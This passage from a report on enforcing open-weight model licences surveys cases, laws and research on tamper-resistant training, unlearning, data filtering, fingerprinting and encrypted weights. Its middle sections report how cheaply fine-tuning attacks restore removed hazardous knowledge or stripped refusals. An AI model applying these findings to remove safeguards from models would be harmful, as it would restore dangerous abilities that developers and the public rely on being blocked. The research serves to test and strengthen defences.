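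| Hosting of Kimi K3 | Cloud companies | They advertised the service | Moonshot | Revenue-sharing contracts |
| ChatBIT | Researchers linked to China's military | They published a paper | Meta, in a statement to the press | No known effect |
| Deepfake adapters | Mostly people using pseudonyms | Researchers searched public websites | Payment companies, then Civitai | Civitai banned them, but many reappeared elsewhere |
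| Undressing websites | Businesses, some with hidden owners | They offered the service to the public | San Francisco's city attorney | One settlement, and ten websites offline or blocked in California |

ChatBIT shows that knowing who broke a use ban is not enough to enforce it. Its creators published a paper under their names and institutions, so Meta knew far more about them than Civitai's users know about each other. They could still disregard the ban because American courts could not reach them and they did not depend on Meta for anything. They could also expect to get Meta's next open-weight model without its approval, since anyone who downloaded it could give them a copy.

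The operators of the undressing websites broke the law to harm people, but a public authority could stop some of them because they needed customers and a way to take payments. A person who creates the same images at home needs neither, and so is harder to stop. Results therefore differ between commercial and safety limits partly because a business that breaks a commercial limit usually has to offer something for sale, while only some of the people who break safety limits do.

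The explanation also applies only to uses that outsiders can see. A consulting firm that secretly ran MiniMax M2.7 to prepare client reports would be a visible company with plenty to lose, but nobody outside the firm would know what it had done. The cases cannot show how often this happens.

Another explanation for the Kimi contracts is that the hosts are paying for help and early access, and would have paid without the licence. K3 is difficult to run because it has 2.8 trillion parameters and, as Willison notes, its files take up 1.56 terabytes. According to 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, the hosting company Modal worked with Moonshot to offer K3 on the day of release. DigitalOcean, another host, adjusted its systems and checked the results against Moonshot's benchmarks. Together AI announced a partnership that also covers Moonshot's future open-weight models.

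The Cursor case also supports this explanation. Moonshot had a commercial partnership involving Fireworks in March 2026, before its licences required hosts to sign an agreement. Fireworks must have had another reason to take part, such as technical support or a good relationship with a developer whose models its customers wanted.

However, Amazon's terms changed when the licence did. According to 中国新闻周刊, earlier Chinese open-weight models generally had permissive licences that did not require cloud companies to share their revenue. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) shows that Amazon was offering Kimi K2.5 by 10 February 2026, along with models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and others, and does not mention payments to their developers. Seven months later, Amazon reportedly agreed to share its revenue from K3. Amazon has a lot of experience running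 large models and could presumably have hosted K3 without much help, so the new clause probably had some effect.

K3 was also better and better known than K2.5, which gave Moonshot more bargaining power whatever its licence required. The investor Guo Tao told 中国新闻周刊 that 30% was probably the most Moonshot could hope for, not what it would finally get. The magazine compares the big cloud platforms to supermarkets, because customers can easily choose another model on the same platform. A cloud company can still afford to give up part of its revenue from a popular model, because customers who come for the model also pay for storage, databases and security.

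Most hosts charged about the same as Moonshot, which was $3 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends and $15 per million that the model produces. 腾讯科技 finds this surprising because hosts with different costs could set their own prices, but it acknowledges that there is no evidence that Moonshot fixed them. A shared obligation to pay Moonshot could explain the similar prices, but hosts could also have chosen to match the best-known seller.

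A better test would be whether hosts below the $20 million threshold also share their revenue. If they do, they must be paying for something other than permission. Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had signed with some smaller cloud platforms, but those may still earn far more than $20 million. Until someone publishes the contracts, the most plausible reading is that the clause leads hosts to negotiate, while Moonshot's technical help and the demand for its models determine what they pay.

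If so, a commercial limit gives less protection to a developer with little else to offer. The university laboratory that released Heron has no support staff and may never publish another model. A hosting company that ignored its non-commercial term would risk bad publicity and a lawsuit the laboratory might not win, but it would not lose a valuable supplier. Safety limits are even weaker, because people who want to commit fraud or harass someone do not want a partnership with the developer.

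### Laws that apply to every holder

Criminal and consumer laws can reach people who have no contract with the developer. Most of them govern what people do with a model's output. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic deepfakes. Since May 2026 it has also required websites that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act applies regardless of which model produced an image or what its licence said. But it is about publication, so it doesn't cover someone who makes an image and keeps it private.

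The United Kingdom has gone further by proposing to ban the tools themselves. In February 2025 the government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply anything made or adapted for generating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison. In November the government proposed an amendment to let approved organisations test whether AI models can produce such images, which testers could not otherwise do without risking prosecution. Parliament was still considering the bill at the end of 2025.

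This offence can apply to later recipients of a model, as a flow-down clause is meant to, but it doesn't depend on each person passing on the terms. Suppose someone fine-tunes an image model to produce abuse images and gives the model to a friend, who gives it to a stranger. All three would commit the offence if they knew what they had, even if none had seen the original licence. Police can also search a home and seize a computer, which a licensor cannot do.

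The offence covers only models "made or adapted" to produce illegal images. A general image model may be able to produce them even though nobody built it for that purpose, and a ban on possessing every such model would make criminals of many ordinary users. The offence therefore suits specialised adapters much better than general models. A similar law for fraud would be harder still to write, because a model that writes persuasive letters can write dishonest ones without being adapted.

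A prosecution in Wisconsin shows how far criminal law can reach. In May 2024 federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg with using Stable Diffusion to create obscene images of children. Investigators said they had found more than 13,000 generated images on his devices. They learned of him from Instagram, which reported his account after he allegedly sent some of the images to a 15-year-old boy. In February 2025 the judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, because the US Constitution protects the possession of obscene material at home when it does not depict a real child. The judge let the charges of producing and sending the images go ahead, and the government appealed the dismissal.

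No contract between Anderegg and the developers of Stable Diffusion mattered to the case, and prosecutors did not need the developers' help. But the investigation began on a hosted service whose operator could see what he sent. Someone who ran the same weights without sending anything to anyone would have been much harder to find.

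## Experiments on building the restriction into the weights

Researchers have tried three main ways of making a forbidden use difficult for someone who already has the weights: training the model to resist later retraining, removing knowledge from the finished model, and leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The last has held up best in controlled tests, but an attacker with suitable data could still undo the tested versions for less than $100. None of the three can enforce a ban on commercial use, because they limit what a model can do regardless of who uses it or why.

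Experiments on tamper resistance usually give a simulated attacker the weights, some training data and a budget, often a number of training steps. Each step adjusts the weights once, using a batch of examples. The researchers then measure how much of the forbidden ability the attacker recovered. They also have to check how the protection affected the model's ordinary abilities, because a method could block the forbidden ability by making the model useless for everything.

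### Training a model to resist retraining

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) noted that model licences already listed restricted tasks and proposed enforcing such restrictions through training. A self-destructing model would work normally on permitted tasks, but retraining it for a blocked task would work no better than starting from an untrained network.

The training has two levels. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker trains a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps. The outer loop measures how well the altered copy performs and adjusts the original so that the next attack will work less well. In simplified symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

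L_permitted(θ) − L_harmful(A(θ))

where L is the model's error on a task and A(θ) is the set of weights after the simulated attack. The first term keeps the error on the permitted task low. Subtracting the second rewards a high error on the harmful task after the attack.

Henderson and colleagues tested building a restriction into the weights of a very small language model, BERT-tiny, using short professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify a person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. They first replaced all pronouns with "they", because otherwise an untrained network could learn the blocked task from ten examples and the restriction would make no difference. An attacker retraining the model to identify gender could try 50 combinations of training settings, with up to 1,000 steps each. The restricted model gave the attacker almost no advantage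 over an untrained network, and it still identified professions well. An older method that did not simulate retraining had no apparent effect.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights. Their method, TAR, minimises

λ₁ × average of L_resist(A(θ)) over many simulated attacks + λ₂ × L_keep(θ)

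The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and ordinary ability. L_keep is low when the model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity stays close to the original's. L_resist is low when an attack has failed.

The choice of L_resist mattered. When the researchers maximised the attacker's error, the model learned to make the error very large for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. For hazardous knowledge, they got better results by rewarding the model for keeping its next-word predictions uncertain after an attack.

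The experiments measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons, not instructions for making them, and guessing scores 25%. The experiments measured ordinary ability with MMLU, a broad exam, leaving out the subjects closest to the hazard. Each protected model was tested against 24 or 26 attacks, which lasted 500 steps by default. The table compares TAR with RMU, a method for removing knowledge after training.

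| Subject and protection | Ordinary ability | Hazard score before attack | Average hazard score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, none | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biology, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry, none | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry, RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Computer security, none | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
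| Computer security, RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Computer security, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR kept the hazard scores low, but it lowered ordinary ability by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was less successful at protecting a model's trained refusals. After retraining, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

TAR proved much less durable in later tests. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retrained the biology version under five configurations. In four of them, its hazard score rose back above 60% after an average of 66 to 126 steps. In the fifth, the score had barely moved after 510 steps. The first four results matter more because an attacker needs only one configuration that works.

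*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of attack. Five of the models had extra protections, including TAR. For each model and attack, the researchers ran 40 trials and looked for the one that produced the most harmful answers without reducing general ability by more than a tenth. Every model's worst score was above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The paper also cites a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report resistance to thousands of training steps, but the best protections last only several hundred when outsiders test them.

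One weakness of TAR is that it simulates a new attack for every adjustment, which makes long attacks too expensive to include in training. *PATCHER*, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), simulates a long attack, records how far it moved the weights, and reuses that displacement, δ, for several adjustments. It minimises

α × L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L_safe(θ)

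so the model learns to answer safely both as released and after the simulated attack. The number α sets the balance between the two.

The researchers tested PATCHER on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion weights. After the model was retrained on one harmful dataset, attacks on a standard set of requests succeeded 18.2% of the time with PATCHER, 56.0% with ordinary safety training, and 91.2% with TAR. After retraining on another harmful dataset, the rates were 71.4% with PATCHER and 76.1% with ordinary safety training. PATCHER's benefit therefore depends heavily on the attacker's data, which the developer cannot choose.

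Protections that work by slowing retraining also face a theoretical obstacle. Training reduces a model's error in small steps, which have to be smaller where the error changes more sharply as the weights move. Rosati and colleagues' own method, SpecDef, exploits this by rearranging the weights so that the model gives the same outputs but is much harder to train. It takes less than 15 seconds to apply to a model with 20 billion weights. But they proved that an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore normal training speed by enlarging the model, and the extra size needed grows only in proportion to the original. Their proof covers a broad class of such protections, though not every kind of tamper resistance. Slower retraining could still help prevent accidents, such as a customer-service company unintentionally weakening a safeguard.

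### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a finished model while leaving the rest intact. RMU does this with further training that scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text and preserves it on ordinary text. This takes much less compute than training a new model, and in tests by Tamirisa and colleagues it reduced ordinary ability by at most 1.5 percentage points.

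Retraining restored the knowledge almost as easily, raising the RMU model's biology score from 31.2% to 64.9%, close to the unprotected model's 70.5%. In four of the five configurations Rosati and colleagues tried, about 20 to 40 steps were enough for a similar recovery. Such a fast recovery suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the weights and that RMU had mainly made it harder to reach.

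Measuring only how often a model complies with hazardous requests can overstate how much knowledge a method has removed. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its method reduced Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with such requests by 91.4%, but the model's score on multiple-choice questions about computer security fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The model had learned to refuse the requests without losing the facts, so someone who had narrowed a problem down to a few options could still use it to pick the right one. When the method did remove substantial knowledge from another model, Granite-4.2-3B, general ability fell too. The paper also tests 100 steps of retraining on the Qwen model, but the result is weak evidence of durability because the model had lost so little knowledge to recover.

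Mixture-of-experts models make it possible to remove knowledge by deleting part of the network. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that moves hazardous knowledge into particular experts, deletes those experts, and then applies a light version of RMU to the rest of the model. Before any further training, the method's score on hazardous questions was within 5 percentage points of the lowest score among usable competing methods in all six settings tested.

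The model kept its general ability but lost knowledge of neighbouring subjects. After hazardous biology was removed from a Gemma 4 model, it scored 59.8% on those subjects, about the same as the 60.4% after RMU. Deleting an expert is a cleaner way to remove knowledge, but it does not separate dangerous facts from the useful science around them.

Unlearned knowledge can also resurface when nobody is attacking the model. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods fail when someone quantizes a model to four bits per weight. The company that hosts Heron-Desk could therefore undo the university laboratory's unlearning by accident. The paper proposes MANSU, a method designed to survive such compression, but the researchers describe it as an improvement, not a complete solution, and tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

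### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering avoids the problem of hidden knowledge by keeping the material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch. They trained one on all 550 billion tokens of the data and others on versions with much of the text related to biological threats removed.

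Their filter first searched each document for terms drawn from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents passed without further checks. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded every document with at least two listed terms, which removed 8.42% of the main training collection. In the other version, they used a small language model to check flagged documents in the final stage of training and restore those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

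The researchers adapted the WMDP biology questions because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the model judged each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on the second test and showed no clear loss on tests unrelated to biology.

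The attacker then retrained the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with protections added after training. Their hazardous knowledge also stayed low after retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text, whereas a post-training protection called circuit breaking quickly lost its effect. Filtering therefore has an advantage over a licence. If the programmer who makes Heron-Desk forgets to pass on the laboratory's terms, her customer-service training still will not restore knowledge that Heron never had.

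Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of 10,000 steps would cost a determined attacker only about $50 in rented computing, if the attacker already had the data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. They think the data may be harder to get, since creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000. The data is less of an obstacle if someone else has already assembled and published it.

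A user can also supply the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each question, the models did well. Adding circuit breaking made this less effective, but no combination of protections withstood both retraining and supplied documents. Filtering therefore offers little protection when the dangerous facts are easy to look up, although the same person could then find those facts with a search tool and no model.

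In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for more dangerous subjects and tried to prevent models from learning it while preserving biology. For example, if a document about growing vegetables mentions an infectious disease in one sentence, the filter could remove that sentence's medical words and keep the rest.

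Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, performed only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology, and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore its medical ability as to restore that of a model treated with RMU. They could still teach the filtered model to refuse medical questions, which suggests that developers can combine the two kinds of protection.

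The results do not show that filtering can remove every kind of harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, from tendencies such as producing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests. A model needs specialist facts to answer a question about altering a virus, but it can insult someone without them. Models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered models.

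### Evo 2 and the protein tests

Developers of biology models already filter the training data of released models. *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* describes Evo 2, a model with up to 40 billion weights that learned to predict DNA sequences from more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the units of genetic code. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They did this to make Evo 2 less useful for designing dangerous viruses while preserving its value for other biological research.

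*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) sets out tests of this filtering that measure, before and after retraining, how well Evo 2 predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations and a virus's ability to cause disease. According to Maiwald and colleagues, another team found that retraining on the excluded genomes improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities. But there is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare it with, so nobody can tell how much ability the filter had removed or how much of it retraining restored.

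Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same protein model, ESM-2, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and the model learns to fill in missing ones. The researchers also tested how closely the model's ranking of the effects of mutations matched laboratory results, with a perfect match scoring 1.

Removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's average score for viral mutations by 0.124 and barely changed its score for other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. Most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered model did best, and some other families showed almost no loss. A filter can therefore look effective on average but do little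 to reduce the risk from a particular virus family.

Further training on the withheld sequences restored the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Its performance on other proteins fell slightly, but by far less than its performance on viral proteins improved. The cost estimate leaves out finding the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public.

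Filtering may be more useful for larger models. The 3-billion-weight model took at least 30 times as much computing to restore as the 150-million-weight one, though it was only 20 times larger. If that trend continued, undoing the filter on a very large model could become expensive. However, applying the trend to a model like Kimi K3 would be a long extrapolation, since Kimi K3 is more than 900 times larger than the biggest model tested. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. They conclude that developers may also need to control access to dangerous biological data or to the models themselves.

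Outsiders know little about how well filtering works in most commercial releases. O'Brien and colleagues found that several large developers said they filtered hazardous material, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

### One training run, several versions

A filter removes knowledge from every copy of a model, including copies that trusted researchers might need. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to produce several versions of a model without training each one separately. The method, GRAM, adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. Text on that subject always updates its module but only sometimes updates the rest of the network, which concentrates much of the specialist knowledge in the module. A developer can then, for example, delete the virology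 module from the public weights and keep it in a hosted version for vaccine researchers.

The researchers trained an 800-million-weight model with modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a module had much the same effect as filtering that subject out of the training data, and the lost knowledge was harder to restore than after unlearning. Producing five versions with GRAM took a fifth as much computing as training five separately filtered models. In further tests with models of up to 5 billion weights, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew.

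The attacker in these tests had only about half a million tokens, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the ability. GRAM helps only if the full version stays under the developer's control, because a leak of the missing module would make the public version complete.

### Restricting an ability and restricting a purpose

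All these methods need a way to tell forbidden material from permitted material. Most licence terms don't provide one, because they restrict purposes, and the same ability can serve many purposes.

Suppose a university releases a model that translates between German and English under a licence that allows only research. A historian uses it to translate 1950s advertisements for a book about consumer culture, and an agency uses it to translate the same advertisements for a company's anniversary campaign. Both enter the same sentences and want the same translations, but only the agency breaks the licence. The model receives no information that distinguishes them. The university could train it to require a stated purpose from each user, but the agency could lie.

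The formula for self-destructing models needs one dataset for the permitted task and another for the harmful one, but here the two would be identical. The first term would reward the model for translating well as released, and the second for translating badly after someone retrained it to translate. At best, the university would get a model that works but is hard to improve by retraining. The agency could use it unchanged, while the historian would struggle to adapt it to old-fashioned German. Unlearning or filtering would leave neither with a translator.

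A developer can still protect its income by restricting what the released model can do. It could publish a general model and sell access to a version with an extra module, such as one trained on a specialised programming language. This differs from a non-commercial licence, because businesses could use the free version and charities would have to pay for the full one. Enforcing a non-commercial licence would take something like hardware that accepts only licensed copies.

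Safety limits are also mostly about purpose, though some come closer to restricting an ability. OpenRAIL-M forbids using a model to interpret medical results. A model like Rathi and Radford's, which scores near chance on medical exams, would be little use to an unqualified person selling diagnoses, but also little use to a student revising for an exam, which the licence allows. Other bans depend on facts that filtering cannot put into the weights, such as whether someone consented to having their voice imitated.

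Llama 2's ban on military use is even harder to build into the weights. ChatBIT was meant to gather information and answer questions, which an ordinary business might also want from a model. Removing those abilities would have made Llama 2 useless to almost everyone, and leaving military texts out of its training data would not have stopped ChatBIT's developers from adding their own.

The methods suit dangers that depend on precise knowledge few people need, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. But some of those people work on vaccines, and they will lose the model's help with this knowledge. The loss is easier to accept when they can use a hosted version or a specialised model under supervision, and when the public version remains good at nearly everything else.

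## Experiments on tracing copies and controlling where weights run

A model cannot detect whether a historian or an advertising agency is using it, but its developer can still make a purpose restriction easier to enforce. The developer can look for copies and derivatives by their fingerprints, which are traits that identify where a model came from, or encrypt the weights so that they run only on hardware and software it has approved. Fingerprinting works well when the developer can examine the suspected model's weights, but is much less reliable when the developer can only send the model questions. Encryption offers more control, but recipients can no longer freely copy and alter the model.

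### Natural similarity between weights

Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights, even if their designs and data are similar. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights much less. A developer can therefore compare the weights of a suspected copy with those of its own model, even if it did nothing to prepare that model before release.

In *SoK*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight fingerprinting methods on 149 versions of seven well-known models. Two of the methods compare weights directly, and four use only the model's answers. The table shows how often these methods gave a derivative a higher similarity score than an unrelated model. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

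| Change to the model | Direct comparison of weights | Answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.1–98.4% | 50.5–61.9% |
| Merging with another model | 98.5–100% | 56.8–67.0% |
| Quantization | 100% | 53.4–74.3% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1% among unrelated models, the two methods that compared weights caught 94.3% and 99.2% of derivatives, while those that used only answers caught 22.7% to 35.6%. That false-alarm rate is still too high for searching a whole website, because a million unrelated models would produce about 10,000 false matches. Shao and colleagues treat finding a suspect as a separate problem, so a developer needs some other reason to test a particular model, such as a similar size and performance.

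Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its weights or flip their signs without changing its answers. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) undoes this by matching the numbers that each model uses to represent the same words. It then compares two types of weight in each layer, using a measure that some other disguises, such as rotating the weights, don't affect. A comparison takes less than 30 seconds on a single gaming graphics card.

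The method perfectly separated 60 related pairs of models from 90 unrelated ones, even though some derivatives had been trained on trillions more tokens. The best method in Shao and colleagues' tests caught only 75% of the derivatives in this harder collection, again with a 1% false-alarm rate. Ninety pairs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent, but no unrelated pair scored above 1.5 out of 100. The collection did not include merged models.

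*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) calculates how often two independently trained models would look at least as similar as the pair in question, which a similarity score alone does not show. This test correctly identified every related pair among the 210 examined. It relies on assumptions about how the models were built and trained, so the paper also proposes a separate test for cases where someone may have disguised the weights.

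Distilled models are harder to trace. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) warns that weight fingerprints are typically weak after distillation or merging unless a method specifically allows for them. Shao and colleagues' two weight comparisons recognised all the distilled models in their tests, and *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports stable similarity after distillation-related changes. But Shao and colleagues count a model as a derivative only if it inherits a substantial share of the original's weights. A network trained from scratch on Heron's answers would have no inherited weights to detect, although OpenRAIL-M would still treat it as a derivative.

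### A false accusation in South Korea

A poorly chosen comparison can make unrelated models look almost identical. On 1 January 2026, the head of the Korean company Sionic AI claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from another Korean company, Upstage, was derived from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he cited a 96.8% similarity between parts of the two models. The accusation was serious because Upstage was competing in a government programme that required companies to train their models from scratch.

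The next day Upstage opened its training records at a public meeting and streamed the event on YouTube. The accuser apologised a day later, saying he had gone public before checking his findings further.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains the mistake. The comparison used only the weights that control the scale of signals inside the network. These are nearly all positive, so any two sets point in roughly the same direction. At the layer where Solar and GLM looked most alike, their raw similarity was 0.99, but an unrelated Microsoft model scored about the same against GLM. When Sionic AI subtracted each model's average and compared what remained, Solar's similarity to GLM fell to 0.02, while a model fine-tuned from GLM still scored about 1.

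Upstage could clear its name quickly because it had kept its training records and was willing to show them. A small laboratory with poor records might find a false accusation much harder to answer.

### Secret prompts

A hosting company does not normally let outsiders inspect its weights. To identify its model in a hosted service, a developer can plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give particular answers to secret prompts. The developer can later send those prompts to the service like any other customer and check for those answers.

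Suppose the university laboratory teaches Heron ten such answers. To the question "What does the lighthouse keeper eat on Tuesdays?", for example, Heron replies "marmalade". If an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each expected answer, the chance that it gives six or more is

P(at least 6) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 10, ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about twice in ten billion trials. The chance of matching any particular six prompts is one in a trillion, and there are C(10, 6) = 210 ways to choose six prompts from ten. Matches on seven or more add very little.

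The threshold of six also allows for some damage to the fingerprint. If each answer had an 80% chance of surviving fine-tuning, a derivative would pass the test about 97% of the time. If merging cut that chance to 30%, the derivative would pass about 5% of the time. The laboratory could catch more derivatives by accepting a single match, but an unrelated model would then pass almost 10% of the time.

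These figures assume that the answers are independent, so a model that gets one right is no more likely to get the others right. That could easily be false, for example if all ten answers come from the same obscure children's book, or if somebody posts the list online and another developer collects it as training data. In the extreme case, an unrelated model would get either all ten answers right or none, and the chance of a false match would be 1%, about 50 million times higher than calculated. The laboratory can reduce this risk by using unrelated prompts, keeping them secret and testing them on many other models.

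The owner also needs to prove that it chose the prompts before the test. Otherwise it could question any model, write down the answers and claim them as its fingerprint. *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by having the owner register a coded summary of the secret with a timestamping service before release.

Hong and colleagues also compared six planted fingerprints on three open-weight models. The table averages the success rates across the models and the versions of each change. Each method defines success differently, so differences within a row are more informative than small differences between rows.

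| Fingerprint | Before changes | After fine-tuning | After merging | After 4-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 26% | 36% | 0% |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | 62% | 57% | 2% | 62% |
| CTCC | 87% | 49% | 40% | 80% |
| iSeal | 67% | 60% | 0% | 57% |
| Watermark in answers | 100% | 89% | 0% | 100% |
| SIMPRINT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hong and colleagues' own method, SIMPRINT, uses 192 ordinary questions, each with two reasonable answers, and edits the model to change its preferred answer to about half of them. Together the answers encode a name, with enough redundancy to recover it when some answers change. The edits lowered average scores on standard tests by at most two percentage points.

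The perfect results need support from other teams, because developers often report better results for their own fingerprints than outsiders find. *FPEdit* (2025), for example, reports that its fingerprint almost always survived quantization, and *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its fingerprints survived fine-tuning. The developers of the older methods in the table also presented them as workable. Hong and colleagues found no false matches, but their published comparison covers only the three original models before marking. They also assumed that the person altering the model did not know the questions.

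### Watermarks in a model's answers

A watermark spreads the evidence across ordinary text instead of relying on a few strange replies. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Someone with the key can count the favoured words, even though readers don't notice the pattern. In 200 words of unmarked text, about 100 should come from the favoured half. A count of 140 or more would occur by chance less than once in ten million texts, again assuming the choices are independent.

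Hosted services can add a watermark in the software that selects each word. That doesn't work for an open-weight model, because anyone can run the weights with different software, so the developer has to train the model itself to produce the watermark. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) does this for answers on chosen subjects. To check whether a model is a copy, the owner runs the detection test five times and records how often it finds the watermark.

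In Hong and colleagues' comparison, this watermark survived quantization on all three models and fine-tuning in eight of nine tests, but disappeared in all twelve merging tests. Merging requires little expertise, and hobbyists often do it to improve a model, so they could remove a watermark unintentionally.

Unlike a secret prompt, a watermark can connect a model to text that somebody has already published or sent. If the victim of a fraud kept a long message, the laboratory might be able to show that Heron or a derivative wrote it. This would still not show who sent it. Many fraudulent messages are also too short to test reliably, and the fraudster could rewrite them or paraphrase them with another program.

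### What a match proves

If the hosting company's service gives nine of Heron's ten secret answers, the laboratory has strong evidence that the company is running Heron or a derivative. It could not learn this from a price list with an unfamiliar model name. A fingerprint could also have identified the base of Composer 2 even if Cursor had removed the references to Kimi.

The match does not prove a breach. The company might have a separate licence, or the programmer who sold it Heron-Desk might have had permission to sell it. If Heron's terms forbid commercial use, the laboratory can combine the match with the company's published prices to show that the company is selling access. If the terms forbid fraud, the match is much less useful, because honest customers and fraudsters use the same service. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* warns that little infrastructure exists for identifying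 misuse, even when someone can trace the model.

Fingerprints could help most against licence drift. If the programmer uploads Heron-Desk to Hugging Face and leaves the base-model entry blank, the laboratory can download the file and compare the weights. Hugging Face could run similar checks on new uploads and ask about a missing licence before thousands of people download the model.

None of these methods can find a model on a private machine, whether a fraudster runs it at home or a firm uses it internally. Fingerprints therefore mainly help enforce commercial limits against companies that sell access to a model.

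### Encrypted weights and secure hardware

A developer could avoid having to search for copies by giving recipients only encrypted weights. Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored or sent, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and its owner can then copy them. Secure hardware is meant to prevent this by creating a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operator cannot read.

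If the laboratory distributed Heron this way, the hosting company would download an encrypted file and start a laboratory-approved program inside the protected area. The chip would then sign a record of the software it had loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This process is called remote attestation. The laboratory's server would check that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the program was the approved one. If both checks passed, the server would send the licence key that decrypts Heron inside the protected area.

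The company could run Heron but could not legitimately extract a usable copy. The laboratory could issue keys for a month at a time, refuse them to businesses without a commercial licence, or approve only a program that blocks certain requests. The program could also count requests, which would help in cases like Moonshot's negotiations with cloud companies over how to audit usage of Kimi K3.

### What exists and what it costs

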